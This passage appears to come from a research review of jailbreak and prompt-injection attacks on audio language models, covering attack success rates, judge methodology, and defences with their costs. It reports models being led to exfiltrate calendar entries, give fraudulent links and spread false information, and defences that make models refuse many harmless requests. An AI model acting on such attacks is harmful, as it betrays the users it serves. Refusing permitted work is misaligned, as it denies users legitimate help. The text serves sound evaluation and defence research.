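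Three of the models can use tools. The attack made them search the web, download a file or email calendar entries to an outsider, with average success rates of 79% to 96%. Voxtral-Mini sent the calendar entries in only 59% of trials because it often asked the user to confirm first.

The evidence doesn't fully support the word "imperceptible" in the title. AudioHijack shapes its perturbation to resemble room echo, and Chen, Wang and colleagues show that this distorts the recording less than ordinary added noise does. However, they use automatic measures of sound quality, not a listening test. They also compare the altered recording with a version of the original that already has echo added, so the measures don't capture the echo itself, which a listener who knows the original might notice.

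In AudioHijack's tests on commercial systems, Chen, Wang and colleagues uploaded files to models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral, with no loudspeakers or devices involved. They used only sounds that had already succeeded on a local model. The table shows how often the hosted models did what the attacker intended.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (%) | Voxtral-Mini (%) | Voxtral-Small (%) |
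|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuse to help | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Spread false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Give a fraudulent link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopt a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuse a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two columns involve little transfer between models, since the attackers optimised the sounds on open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. The hosted versions may differ in details such as how they describe tools to the model. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because the attackers optimised its sounds on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a language model of 3 billion parameters instead of 24 billion.

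The average fell from 72% on Voxtral-Mini to 45% on Voxtral-Small. That is still much higher than AudioJailbreak's 14% average for transfer between models, although the tasks differ and the sounds had passed a first selection. The identical encoder probably helps, because both language models receive information derived from the same vectors. The fraudulent link transferred worst, perhaps because it works only if the model reproduces an exact web address.

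## What do the published success rates measure?

A success rate depends not only on the attack and the model but also on the judge, the number of attempts, the list of requests and which part of the answer the judge receives. For example, when Kang and colleagues read AutoDAN prompts aloud to LLaMA-Omni, the success rate for the same 520 answers was 95.7% with one judge and 24.2% with another.

### Three kinds of judge

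The 95.7% success rate comes from counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The 24.2% rate comes from a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is harmful and on topic.

For JALMBench, Peng and colleagues score answers with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, which they give OpenAI's usage policies and the five-point scale. Refusals and vague answers score 1 or 2. An answer scores 3 if it engages with the request too readily but contains nothing plainly prohibited, 4 if it contains prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request, and 5 if it fully complies. Scores of 4 and 5 count as successes.

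The table applies these rules to six kinds of answer. The last column uses the policy that Feng and colleagues wrote for their judge, an open safety model that outputs only yes or no. The entries follow from the written definitions, and a real judge may score an answer differently.

| Answer | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned judge (Kang and colleagues) | Score of 4 or 5 (Peng and colleagues) | Yes/no policy (Feng and colleagues) |
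|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| "Sure, I can help", then nothing | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Harmless answer to a misheard question | success | failure | failure | failure |
| General remarks on the subject | success | probably failure | failure | failure |
| Prohibited content that doesn't answer the request | success | failure | success | probably failure |
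| Apology, then the requested instructions | failure | success | success | success |

The second row is a common case. Peng and colleagues report that Gemini-2.0 and SALMONN often agreed to help and then stopped.

On LLaMA-Omni, the choice of judge changes the ranking of the attacks as well as the numbers.

| Spoken input to LLaMA-Omni | No refusal phrase (%) | Harmful and on topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
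| Plain request | 92.8 | 52.3 |
| GCG | 95.5 | 54.6 |
| BEAST | 93.8 | 52.3 |
| AutoDAN | 95.7 | 24.2 |
| White-box AdvWave | 98.1 | 75.1 |

The success rates for all five inputs are within about 5 percentage points of each other when success means that the answer contains no refusal phrase, and AutoDAN has the second-highest rate. AutoDAN has the lowest rate, well below the plain request, when the fine-tuned judge scores the answers. At least 371 of the 520 answers to AutoDAN prompts must therefore have contained neither a refusal phrase nor relevant harmful content.

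Searching for refusal phrases can also understate success. For black-box AdvWave on GPT-4o, Kang and colleagues report a success rate of 89.1% by refusal phrases and 99.4% by the fine-tuned judge. The gap is widest for financial advice, where the phrase search counts 23 successes in 30 requests and the judge counts 29, and for privacy, where the counts are 24 and 30. Some of GPT-4o's responses may have included a statement that it could not give personal financial advice, followed by such advice, which would fit the last row of the first table. Since the phrase search overstates success on one model and understates it on another, no fixed correction can convert its results into those of a better judge.

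### Checking the judge against people

Peng and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores on a sample of 180 answers, drawn from the plain requests and all eight attacks. Two graduate students labelled each answer as a success or a failure, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final labels agreed with GPT-4o's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

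$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They disagreed on three answers, so $p_o$ is 0.983. If GPT-4o had labelled half of the sample as successes, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.967, which matches the published figure.

In all three disagreements, GPT-4o counted a success where people judged the answer safe. Peng and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which is three out of all 180 answers. A false-positive rate normally divides by the harmless answers alone, and with about 93 of those it would be 3.2%. The share of GPT-4o's successes that were wrong, about three in 90, is more useful for correcting a published success rate. At that rate, a published 90% would be about 87%.

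The sample size is slightly puzzling. Peng and colleagues say they took one success and one failure for each of 12 models under each of nine conditions, which would make 216 answers. Some combinations had no successes or no failures to draw from, but their detailed results show only five such gaps.

Two further checks used a larger sample of 1,080 answers. When GPT-4o judged each answer three times with some randomness, its verdict changed on 0.83% of them. Two other language models, given the same instructions, mostly agreed with GPT-4o (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several judges, was 0.913), so the results don't depend much on the choice of GPT-4o as judge. All three models applied the policy in the instructions, which also prohibits plagiarism, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so a success in JALMBench is not always a dangerous answer.

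None of these checks shows how reliable the judge is over a long search. Suppose it wrongly flags harmless answers at random, at a rate of one in 1,000. The chance of at least one false success is then 3% over 30 attempts and 45% over 600. A check of 180 answers can't rule out an error rate that small. Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem in their Best-of-N experiments by reading every answer that GPT-4o had flagged.

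### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works on 5% of attempts would succeed on 40% of requests within ten attempts and on 87% within 40, with no change to the attack or the model.

Real searches usually gain less than this, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the model always refuses the other half. The average chance is still 5%, but 40 attempts now succeed on only 49% of requests. The same holds for any mixture. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ and the average of these is $\bar{p}$, then

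$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

Yang and colleagues found that, on average, 51.4% of the tested models' answers to spoken questions were harmful. With five attempts per question, at least one succeeded on 69.14% of questions. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 51.4% chance of success, that figure would have been 97%.

Attempts on the same request can also depend on each other. Resubmitting the same recording to a model that always picks its most probable token barely raises the chance of success. Rounding errors still cause a little variation, which Hughes and colleagues consider a small contributor to Best-of-N's success. In a PAIR-style loop, each new prompt builds on earlier failures, so the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns from them or fall as it uses up its most promising approaches.

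Differences in difficulty could explain the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to Best-of-N. If every request had the same chance $p$, the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts would be $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks by a constant factor each time. But if the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

This falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of $N$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a statistical study of Best-of-N, treats as well established that averaging over different success rates produces power laws or near power laws, but it disputes that the measured curve is a clean one. It also argues that the change to exponential behaviour that other researchers reported at large $N$ could result from the limited size of the datasets. A short list of requests contains few very hard ones, and these determine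 what happens after thousands of attempts. Curves fitted to a few hundred attempts are therefore a poor basis for claims about a million attempts.

### Budgets and times in JALMBench

Three of JALMBench's attacks make many attempts on each request, with very different limits on the number of attempts. The table gives each attack's limit, its average success rate over 12 models and the average number of attempts in its successful searches. The last two columns are calculated from those figures. One is the average number of attempts successful searches would need if every attempt on every request had the same chance of success. The other is roughly the average number of attempts per request when failed searches, which always reach the limit, are included.

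| Attack | Maximum attempts | Success (%) | Attempts when successful | Predicted with equal chances | Attempts including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 40 | 90.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 88.9 | 57.7 | 198 | 118 |
| Black-box AdvWave | 30 | 96.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 5 |

Best-of-N's successes came much earlier than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. It must succeed quickly on many requests, so most of its 600 attempts go to requests where it succeeds late or never. PAP's results are close to the equal-chance prediction, but this may be a coincidence because the figures combine 12 models with different levels of resistance.

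The other text-transferred attacks made far fewer attempts per request, one each for DAN and DeepInception and three for ICA. A single version of ICA succeeded on 20% of requests on average, but Peng and colleagues report 42.3% because they count a request as a success if any of the three versions works.

They also timed the attacks, counting the time spent preparing the audio and running queries up to the first success. These times leave out failed searches, an omission that matters most for Best-of-N. SSJ and the 18 fixed audio edits, which succeeded about half the time, took about 10 seconds per request, compared with at least 100 seconds for most attacks with success rates above 60%.

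The paper's detailed results are more reliable for these rates than its summary of the defences, where the columns are mislabelled. The summary lists Best-of-N's 88.9% under SSJ and puts Best-of-N at 54.2%.

### Which requests are on the list

The average success rate also depends on which subjects the requests cover. In Kang and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, AutoDAN succeeded on 13% of the requests about illegal activity and 83% of those about economic harm. Black-box AdvWave's results varied much less, with at least 29 successes out of 30 in every category.

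Peng and colleagues found a similar spread in JALMBench. Averaged over all models and attacks, a request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time, and a request for a fake news story that could cause panic succeeded 67% of the time.

Researchers may also remove requests before they calculate the rate. Chen and colleagues, for example, leave out those that a model answers without any attack, which changes the meaning of the result. If $b$ is the success rate of the plain requests and $S$ is the rate with the attack, the rate among the remaining requests is

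$$\frac{S-b}{1-b}$$

provided that the attack doesn't spoil any request that already worked. White-box AdvWave's 75.1% on LLaMA-Omni, where plain requests already scored 52.3%, would become 48%. Both figures are legitimate, but the first measures how often the attacker gets a harmful answer and the second measures how often the attack turns a failure into a success.

Exclusions can also leave very few requests. Seven successes out of eight give a rate of 87.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 98%. The same rate on 520 requests would have an interval of about 85% to 90%. That interval is too narrow for AdvBench because many of its 520 requests are near-duplicates. Peng and colleagues used a 50-request version with the duplicates removed.

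These effects are hard to separate after the fact, as two tests of white-box AdvWave show. Kang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on Qwen2-Audio than on LLaMA-Omni (88.4% against 75.1%), while Peng and colleagues found the reverse (82.9% against 88.2%). The teams used different requests and judges, and Peng and colleagues also switched off the term that disguises the sound, because the attack succeeded more often without it.

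### When the answer is spoken

Many audio language models answer in speech, but the judges in these studies read text. Kang and colleagues rely on the text generally matching the speech, but do not report how often the two differed.

A transcript can miss harm that lies in the voice. A message asking someone to call the bank looks harmless in writing, but it could help a fraudster if the model speaks it in the voice of the victim's daughter. Tone can also turn an ordinary sentence into a threat or a sexual remark, and Kang and colleagues list violent and erotic tones among the safety problems specific to audio. A transcript can also overstate the harm, if the written answer contains harmful instructions but the speech is too garbled to follow.

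People could listen to a random sample of answers and record how often hearing the voice changes the verdict from success to failure, or from failure to success. This check matters most for attacks by a third party, where the harm comes from what the victim hears.

### Misheard requests and off-topic answers

When a model misinterprets a spoken request and answers a different, harmless question, the main success rate should count the attack as failed. Reports should also count these misinterpretations separately, because a model that recognizes speech poorly can seem as safe as one that refuses harmful requests.

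DiVA had the lowest success rate of the 12 models in JALMBench, at 34.7% averaged over the plain requests and all eight attacks, just below GPT-4o-Audio at 35.2%. But DiVA answered only 36.0% of the spoken quiz questions correctly, while GPT-4o-Audio answered 88.6%.

A model may give a harmful answer to the wrong question, such as one of the example questions in an ICA prompt. These answers need a separate category because the JALMBench scale can count them as successes, while a judge that checks relevance would not.

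Feng and colleagues deal with some of these problems before the attack begins. They transcribe each recording with Whisper-large-v3 and generate it again if the error rate is too high, which for English means above 25% of words. In a trial with 160 edited recordings, the average error rate was 1.9%. Their judge also counts an answer as a failure if it addresses only the harmless parts of a mixed request.

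The filter shows that Whisper could recognize the words, which doesn't guarantee that the target model could. Researchers could test this more directly by asking the target to repeat the request in a separate conversation. It might refuse to repeat something harmful, so they could use harmless requests of the same length, with the same voice and edits.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the model refuses many requests, including harmless ones. MOSS-Audio-4B gave harmful answers to at most 12% of requests under any of Feng and colleagues' attacks, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

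### An evaluation that counts the cost

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models, using the same voice software, judge and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They submitted the requests only as audio. Some of the models, such as Qwen3-Omni and Mistral's two Voxtral models, are newer than those in JALMBench. The judge's labels agreed with human labels (kappa = 0.858).

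In three of the attacks, a language model rewrites the request once before text-to-speech reads it aloud. The literal attack adds typical jailbreak instructions, narrative framing gives the target model a role to play, and content dilution surrounds the request with harmless tasks. The other two attacks are versions of Best-of-N with 20 attempts. Acoustic Best-of-N varies the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the synthetic voice, and signal Best-of-N edits the finished recording.

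The table gives the average success rate and the total time per request, from preparing the audio to judging the answer. The last column is that time divided by the success rate, which estimates the time needed for one success.

| Attack | Attempts | Success (%) | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 47 |
| Literal attack | 1 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 61 |
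| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6 | 11.9 | 32 |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 68 |
| Acoustic Best-of-N | 20 | 45.8 | 74.8 | 163 |
| Signal Best-of-N | 20 | 22.3 | 58.5 | 262 |

Acoustic Best-of-N has the highest success rate, but narrative framing takes about a fifth of the time per success. An attacker could try six different stories in the time one acoustic search takes. If the five extra stories together raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, narrative framing would match the acoustic attack. Feng and colleagues did not test repeated rewriting, so the table doesn't show which attack would succeed more often given equal time.

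The times are only approximate. Feng and colleagues generated plain recordings in batches of 64 and acoustic variants in batches of 24. Each acoustic variant took about 2.2 seconds to generate and each plain recording 0.3 seconds, although they were similar in length. The smaller batches probably explain much of the difference, and regenerating unclear recordings may explain some of it. If each acoustic variant took 0.3 seconds to generate, the acoustic attack would take about 82 seconds per success, still more than twice as long as narrative framing.

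The acoustic attack's 45.8% success rate doesn't measure how much the voice contributed, because most of the recordings also changed the words. Only 283 of the 2,000 were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. Feng and colleagues take the result as evidence that different ways of speaking the same request can substantially change a model's behaviour, but isolating the effect of the voice would require an English-only version of the attack or typed versions of the translations.

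The results also show that the independence formula can be a poor predictor of a search's success rate. Twenty independent attempts at the plain rate of 7.1% would succeed on 77% of requests. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging gives 51%, so differences between models account for much of the error. Predictions for individual models can still be too low or too high. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain requests, so the formula predicts no successes, but acoustic Best-of-N succeeded on 24%. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22% of the plain requests, which gives a prediction of 99%, but the acoustic attack reached only 55%.

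The success rate of narrative framing varied even more, from 5% on Audio Flamingo 3 to 86% on the larger Voxtral model. On Audio Flamingo 3, all three rewriting attacks did worse than the plain request, so an attacker who knows the target would choose a different method from one who relies on the averages. Feng and colleagues' overall average of 24.5% slightly understates the attacks' success because it includes the plain requests. The five attacks alone average 28.0%.

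### What a comparable report must state

A reader can compare two success rates only if both reports give the following details:

- the exact model version, its settings for choosing tokens, and the version of the attack, including which AdvWave
- the judge, its instructions and threshold, and a human check on answers from the same attack
- the success rate after one attempt and after several larger budgets, with an explanation of what changes between attempts and whether the attacker uses feedback
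- the source and subjects of the requests, how many remain after exclusions, and the success rate of the plain requests in speech and text
- whether the judge received text or audio, and how many answers were refusals, misunderstandings, harmful but off topic, or unusable
- the time and number of queries per request, including failed searches

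## Which defences lower the success rate, and at what cost?

Simple audio processing, such as adding noise, stops many attacks that rely on optimised sounds but does little against attacks that change the words. Safety prompts and filters have some effect on both kinds of attack, but an attacker who can make 30 or more attempts usually still succeeds. Several of the defences that lower the success rate most also make models refuse many more harmless requests.

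### Where a defence can act

A developer can process the incoming recording, check its transcript, add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), change the model's internal activity, or filter its response.

Processing the recording should disrupt optimised perturbations, because they depend on fine details of the waveform. It should do little against a persuasive story, because any processing that made the story unintelligible would also make ordinary requests unintelligible.

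A transcript filter can check the words of a spoken role-play prompt, but optimised noise produces no useful transcript. The filter could still catch white-box AdvWave, because a voice speaks the harmful request clearly before the noise begins. It would miss the AudioJailbreak recordings in which music replaces the request. In SSJ, the attacker types most of the request and spells out the harmful word aloud, so the filter would have to combine the transcript with the typed text.

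A system prompt relies on the model's own understanding of the input, so it could help against any type of attack, but an attack that overrides the model's safety training may override the prompt too. Changing the model's internal activity could also work against attacks that use either words or sounds, but it requires access to the weights.

A response filter checks the model's response, so it should catch instructions for a fraud whether the attacker elicited them with a story or an optimised car-horn sound. It would miss harm conveyed by tone of voice. It would probably also miss many third-party attacks, in which the response may be only a rude refusal or an ordinary-looking link.

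### Prompts and response filters in JALMBench

Peng and colleagues tested five general-purpose defences on their 12 models. Three are safety prompts from the earlier projects JailbreakBench, FigStep and AdaShield, with words such as "image" changed to "audio". The other two, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, filter the written response. The table gives average success rates and accuracy on the spoken quiz. The second column covers the plain requests and all eight attacks. The Best-of-N column corrects for mislabelled headings in the paper.

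| Defence | All inputs (%) | Plain request (%) | PAP (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Black-box AdvWave (%) | Quiz accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 21.5 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 96.2 | 40.3 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 43.7 | 11.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| FigStep prompt | 40.5 | 9.2 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 38.0 |
| AdaShield prompt | 34.1 | 9.4 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 34.0 |
| Azure filter | 43.1 | 12.6 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 40.1 |
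| Llama Guard filter | 35.7 | 0.4 | 82.1 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 40.2 |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all harmful answers to plain requests but reduced black-box AdvWave's success rate only to 81.0%. The number of attempts probably explains much of the difference. The filter blocked between 61% and 98% of successes for inputs that get a single attempt, but between 9% and 30% for the four attacks that make at least 18 attempts.

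If a filter cut the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 5%, for example, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts at each request would still succeed on 79% of requests, compared with 99.9% without the filter.

The defences generally make attackers work harder. With AdaShield, successful searches took 6.3 rounds instead of 4.3 for black-box AdvWave and 105.5 attempts instead of 57.7 for Best-of-N. The reported average increase across these two attacks and PAP is 118.6% for Llama Guard, 72.1% for Azure and 63.8% for AdaShield, although AdaShield's three individual increases average only 48%. These figures leave out failed searches. AdvWave seemed to need slightly fewer rounds with the JailbreakBench prompt (3.9) than with no defence, possibly because some slow searches failed and so weren't counted.

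AdaShield lowered quiz accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, but DiVA's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio's from 44.2% to 25.3%. Both losses exceed the 6.3 points that Peng and colleagues describe as the maximum. Gemini-2.0 lost only 1.3 points, while its average attack success rate across all inputs fell from 61.7% to 20.7%. A developer therefore can't judge how much a defence prompt will lower one model's accuracy from its effect on another.

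The filters hardly affected the quiz results, but the quiz covers general knowledge, so it can't measure how often a filter would block a harmless answer about medicines or computer security.

The filters also judged each response without the request. Peng and colleagues had tried to transcribe the recordings but could not do so accurately for some of the edited ones. Whisper-large-v3 made few errors on the edited recordings in Feng and colleagues' trial, so a better recogniser or milder edits might make transcript filtering practical. Azure's filter covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which probably explains why it missed many answers that Llama Guard caught.

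### Harmless requests and delay

Feng and colleagues measured both attack success and refusals of 100 harmless requests on their ten open models. They tested a defensive system prompt and VoiceShield, a Whisper-based classifier that checks the recording before the model receives it.

| Input | No defence (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
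| Success of plain harmful requests | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Success of literal attack | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Success of narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Success of content dilution | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Success of acoustic Best-of-N | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Success of signal Best-of-N | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |

VoiceShield almost eliminated the literal attack, which adds typical jailbreak instructions, but blocked fewer than half of the plain requests that would have succeeded. It may detect jailbreak wording better than harmful subjects. VoiceShield failed almost completely against Acoustic Best-of-N, but that doesn't necessarily mean an unusual voice was the cause, because the attack had 20 chances to get past the classifier, mostly in languages other than English.

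The prompt worked much better against both Best-of-N attacks, but models given the prompt refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Some of its apparent protection may therefore come from the models refusing requests more often in general.

Delay was a smaller drawback. VoiceShield's check took 0.14 seconds. For requests that all ten models answered, the total time, including the judge's, rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. For requests that all ten refused, it fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the model. The 4.5-second average with the defensive prompt is weak evidence of faster answers, because it covers only the two requests that all ten models answered, compared with 23 of the 200 without a defence.

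### Guards that check more than the words

A guard that receives the recording can use information that a transcript leaves out. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *AudioGuard* that text prompts read aloud barely test this ability, because a filter could handle them using only the transcript. They also warn that using a large audio language model as the guard can be expensive, and that its judgements may depend on how the developer words its instructions.

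*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yudong Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that examines speech, other sounds and typed text together. The paper's benchmark, SACRED-Bench, combines harmful and harmless material in one recording through overlapping speech, conversations between several people, or speech mixed with other sounds. The typed question refers to the recording but contains nothing explicitly harmful.

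In an outside test, these attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with all its safety guardrails on. A commercial model's built-in protections can therefore miss harm that emerges only from the combination of text and audio.

### Cleaning or altering the recording

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared defences that process the audio with two text-based ones, which give the model either a reminder to be safe or examples of refusals. The table averages attack success over Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The PAIR and PAP prompts were text jailbreaks read aloud, and were not rewritten further in response to the audio model's answers. The last column gives Qwen2-Audio's word error rate when transcribing ordinary speech.

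| Defence | White-box AdvWave (%) | Gupta and colleagues' attack (%) | PAIR prompts (%) | PAP prompts (%) | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 6.9 |
| Random noise | 15.0 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 42.9 | 12.1 |
| Smoothing | 18.4 | 20.5 | 34.1 | 42.8 | 8.7 |
| Downsampling | 21.5 | 11.1 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 7.9 |
| Safety reminder | 20.6 | 20.9 | 28.3 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
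| Refusal examples | 22.3 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 15.8 |
| ALMGuard | 4.6 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |

Noise, smoothing and downsampling greatly reduced the success rate of the optimised sounds but hardly affected that of the reworded requests. The text-based defences worked somewhat better against these, but they also made Qwen2-Audio worse at transcription, apparently because it began refusing ordinary requests.

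On LLaMA-Omni, the three kinds of processing reduced white-box AdvWave's success rate from 78.1% to between 54% and 57%. Kang and colleagues found that plain requests succeeded 52.3% of the time, so the processing may have removed most of the optimised sound's effect, leaving a model that often answers harmful requests even without it.

ALMGuard reduced the rate on LLaMA-Omni to 2.9%, so it seems to add refusals as well as disrupt the attack. It uses the same mathematics as a universal attack, but the target is a refusal:

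$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\left(M(S(\tilde{x}_i) + m\odot\delta),\, y^{\text{refuse}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_K$ are jailbreak recordings, $S$ converts each one to a mel-spectrogram, and $\delta$ is a single perturbation that the developer adds to every input. The mask $m$ contains ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies it by $\delta$ entry by entry, which confines the change to 48 of the 128 frequency bands.

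Jin and colleagues used a mask to limit changes to frequency bands that strongly affect refusal but have relatively little effect on transcription. The word error rate rose to 26.9% without the mask. Even with the mask, the quality of Qwen2-Audio's responses to ordinary audio tasks fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a ten-point scale.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tried to remove an optimised sound's effect from the neurons it disturbs most. For each neuron $i$, they measured the average difference in activity between the original recording $x$ and the attacked version $\tilde{x}$:

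$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(\tilde{x}_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|$$

$A_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ is the number of positions in the sequence. They then replaced the activity of the most affected neurons with values from a clean recording, a technique called activation patching.

In tests on Qwen2-Audio, ordinary noise-removal software raised the share of attacked recordings that got no harmful response from 20.5% to 99.2%. But it lowered the quality of the model's answers to harmless inputs from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. Patching 5% of the language model's neurons protected the model about as well and preserved answer quality (6.80).

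These two results come from different versions of the defence. Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety by patching in values from the original, unattacked recording, which a real developer wouldn't have, but measured quality using a denoised copy. The method also triples the computation needed to run the model, not counting the noise removal.

Other teams try to make the model refuse by changing its weights or hidden states. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary safety fine-tuning makes models reject harmless requests, a problem they address in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection in Large Audio Language Models*. SARSteer, by Lin and colleagues (2025), instead adds a text-derived refusal direction to the model's hidden states while it processes audio. It also includes a step meant to limit refusals of harmless requests.

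Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine a detector with a change to the model's later layers. The detector reads a hidden state from a middle layer and gives a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, small added components change each later hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, BAh$$

$A$ and $B$ are trained matrices, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. Liao and colleagues designed AEGIS after finding that middle layers could still distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless inputs, even though the model gave refusal words almost no probability. They call this mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap.

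They also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns show the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. The last column shows the change in refusals of harmless spoken requests from XSTest, which tests whether models are too cautious.

| Defence | AJailBench (%) | JALMBench voices, languages and SSJ (%) | SACRED-Bench conversations (%) | Harmless refusals (points) |
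|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Yang and colleagues' safety training | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| Whisper transcription | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

AEGIS did best in this comparison, even though Liao and colleagues excluded each benchmark from its training before testing on it. ALMGuard may have done poorly because these benchmarks appear to contain no optimised sounds, the kind of attack it handles best. SARSteer increased refusals of harmless requests, which conflicts with the claim in its abstract that it preserves responses to them. Liao and colleagues retrained the competing methods on their own data, so their results may differ from what the original teams would get with careful tuning.

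Transcription had opposite effects on two of the benchmarks, possibly because it made harmful content in the conversations easier to recognise but also helped the model understand translated or spelled-out requests that it would otherwise have misheard.

Across six models, AEGIS reduced the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from each benchmark, and to 2.6% when it didn't. In the first case, refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Liao and colleagues call this increase marginal, but on Voxtral-Small the rate more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%. On Qwen2-Audio, the detector kept the increase to 5.3 points, compared with 21.9 points when the change was applied to every input.

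The detector might partly be recognising unusual formats, because its harmful training examples include role-plays and conversations, while its harmless ones are mostly ordinary requests and instructions. Testing it on harmless role-plays and conversations would show how often it wrongly flags them.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has the model's weights and knows how a defence works can include it in the optimisation. If $D$ is the defence's processing, $a$ the spoken request and $b$ the added sound, white-box AdvWave becomes

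$$\min_b\; \mathcal{L}\left(M(D(a \,\|\, b)),\, y\right)$$

Jin and colleagues tested all six defences in their comparison on LLaMA-Omni against white-box AdvWave attacks that took the defence into account. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence except ALMGuard. Against ALMGuard, the success rate was 11.9% below the original attack's 78.1%, or about 66% if the difference is in percentage points. ALMGuard was still the strongest defence, but the success rate against it had been only 2.9% when the attacker ignored the defence.

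The attack succeeded more often with smoothing than with no defence. Jin and colleagues suggest that optimising the sound through the smoothing made it more robust. Optimising with simulated room echoes has a similar effect for AudioJailbreak.

Djanibekov and colleagues say their defence holds against an attacker with full access to the model, but they computed their attacks on the undefended version. A stronger test would compute the gradient through the noise removal and patching too. Liao and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test attacks aimed at AEGIS. An attacker who knew its weights could add the risk score $g$ to the loss and search for a sound that keeps the score low.

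The repeated searches in JALMBench and in Feng and colleagues' study are a weaker test of this kind. The attacker can keep trying until something gets past the defence, but doesn't design the attack around it. This is closer to what an ordinary customer of a hosted model can do, since the developer can keep the weights and the defence secret. A user who runs an open model can simply remove an added defence.
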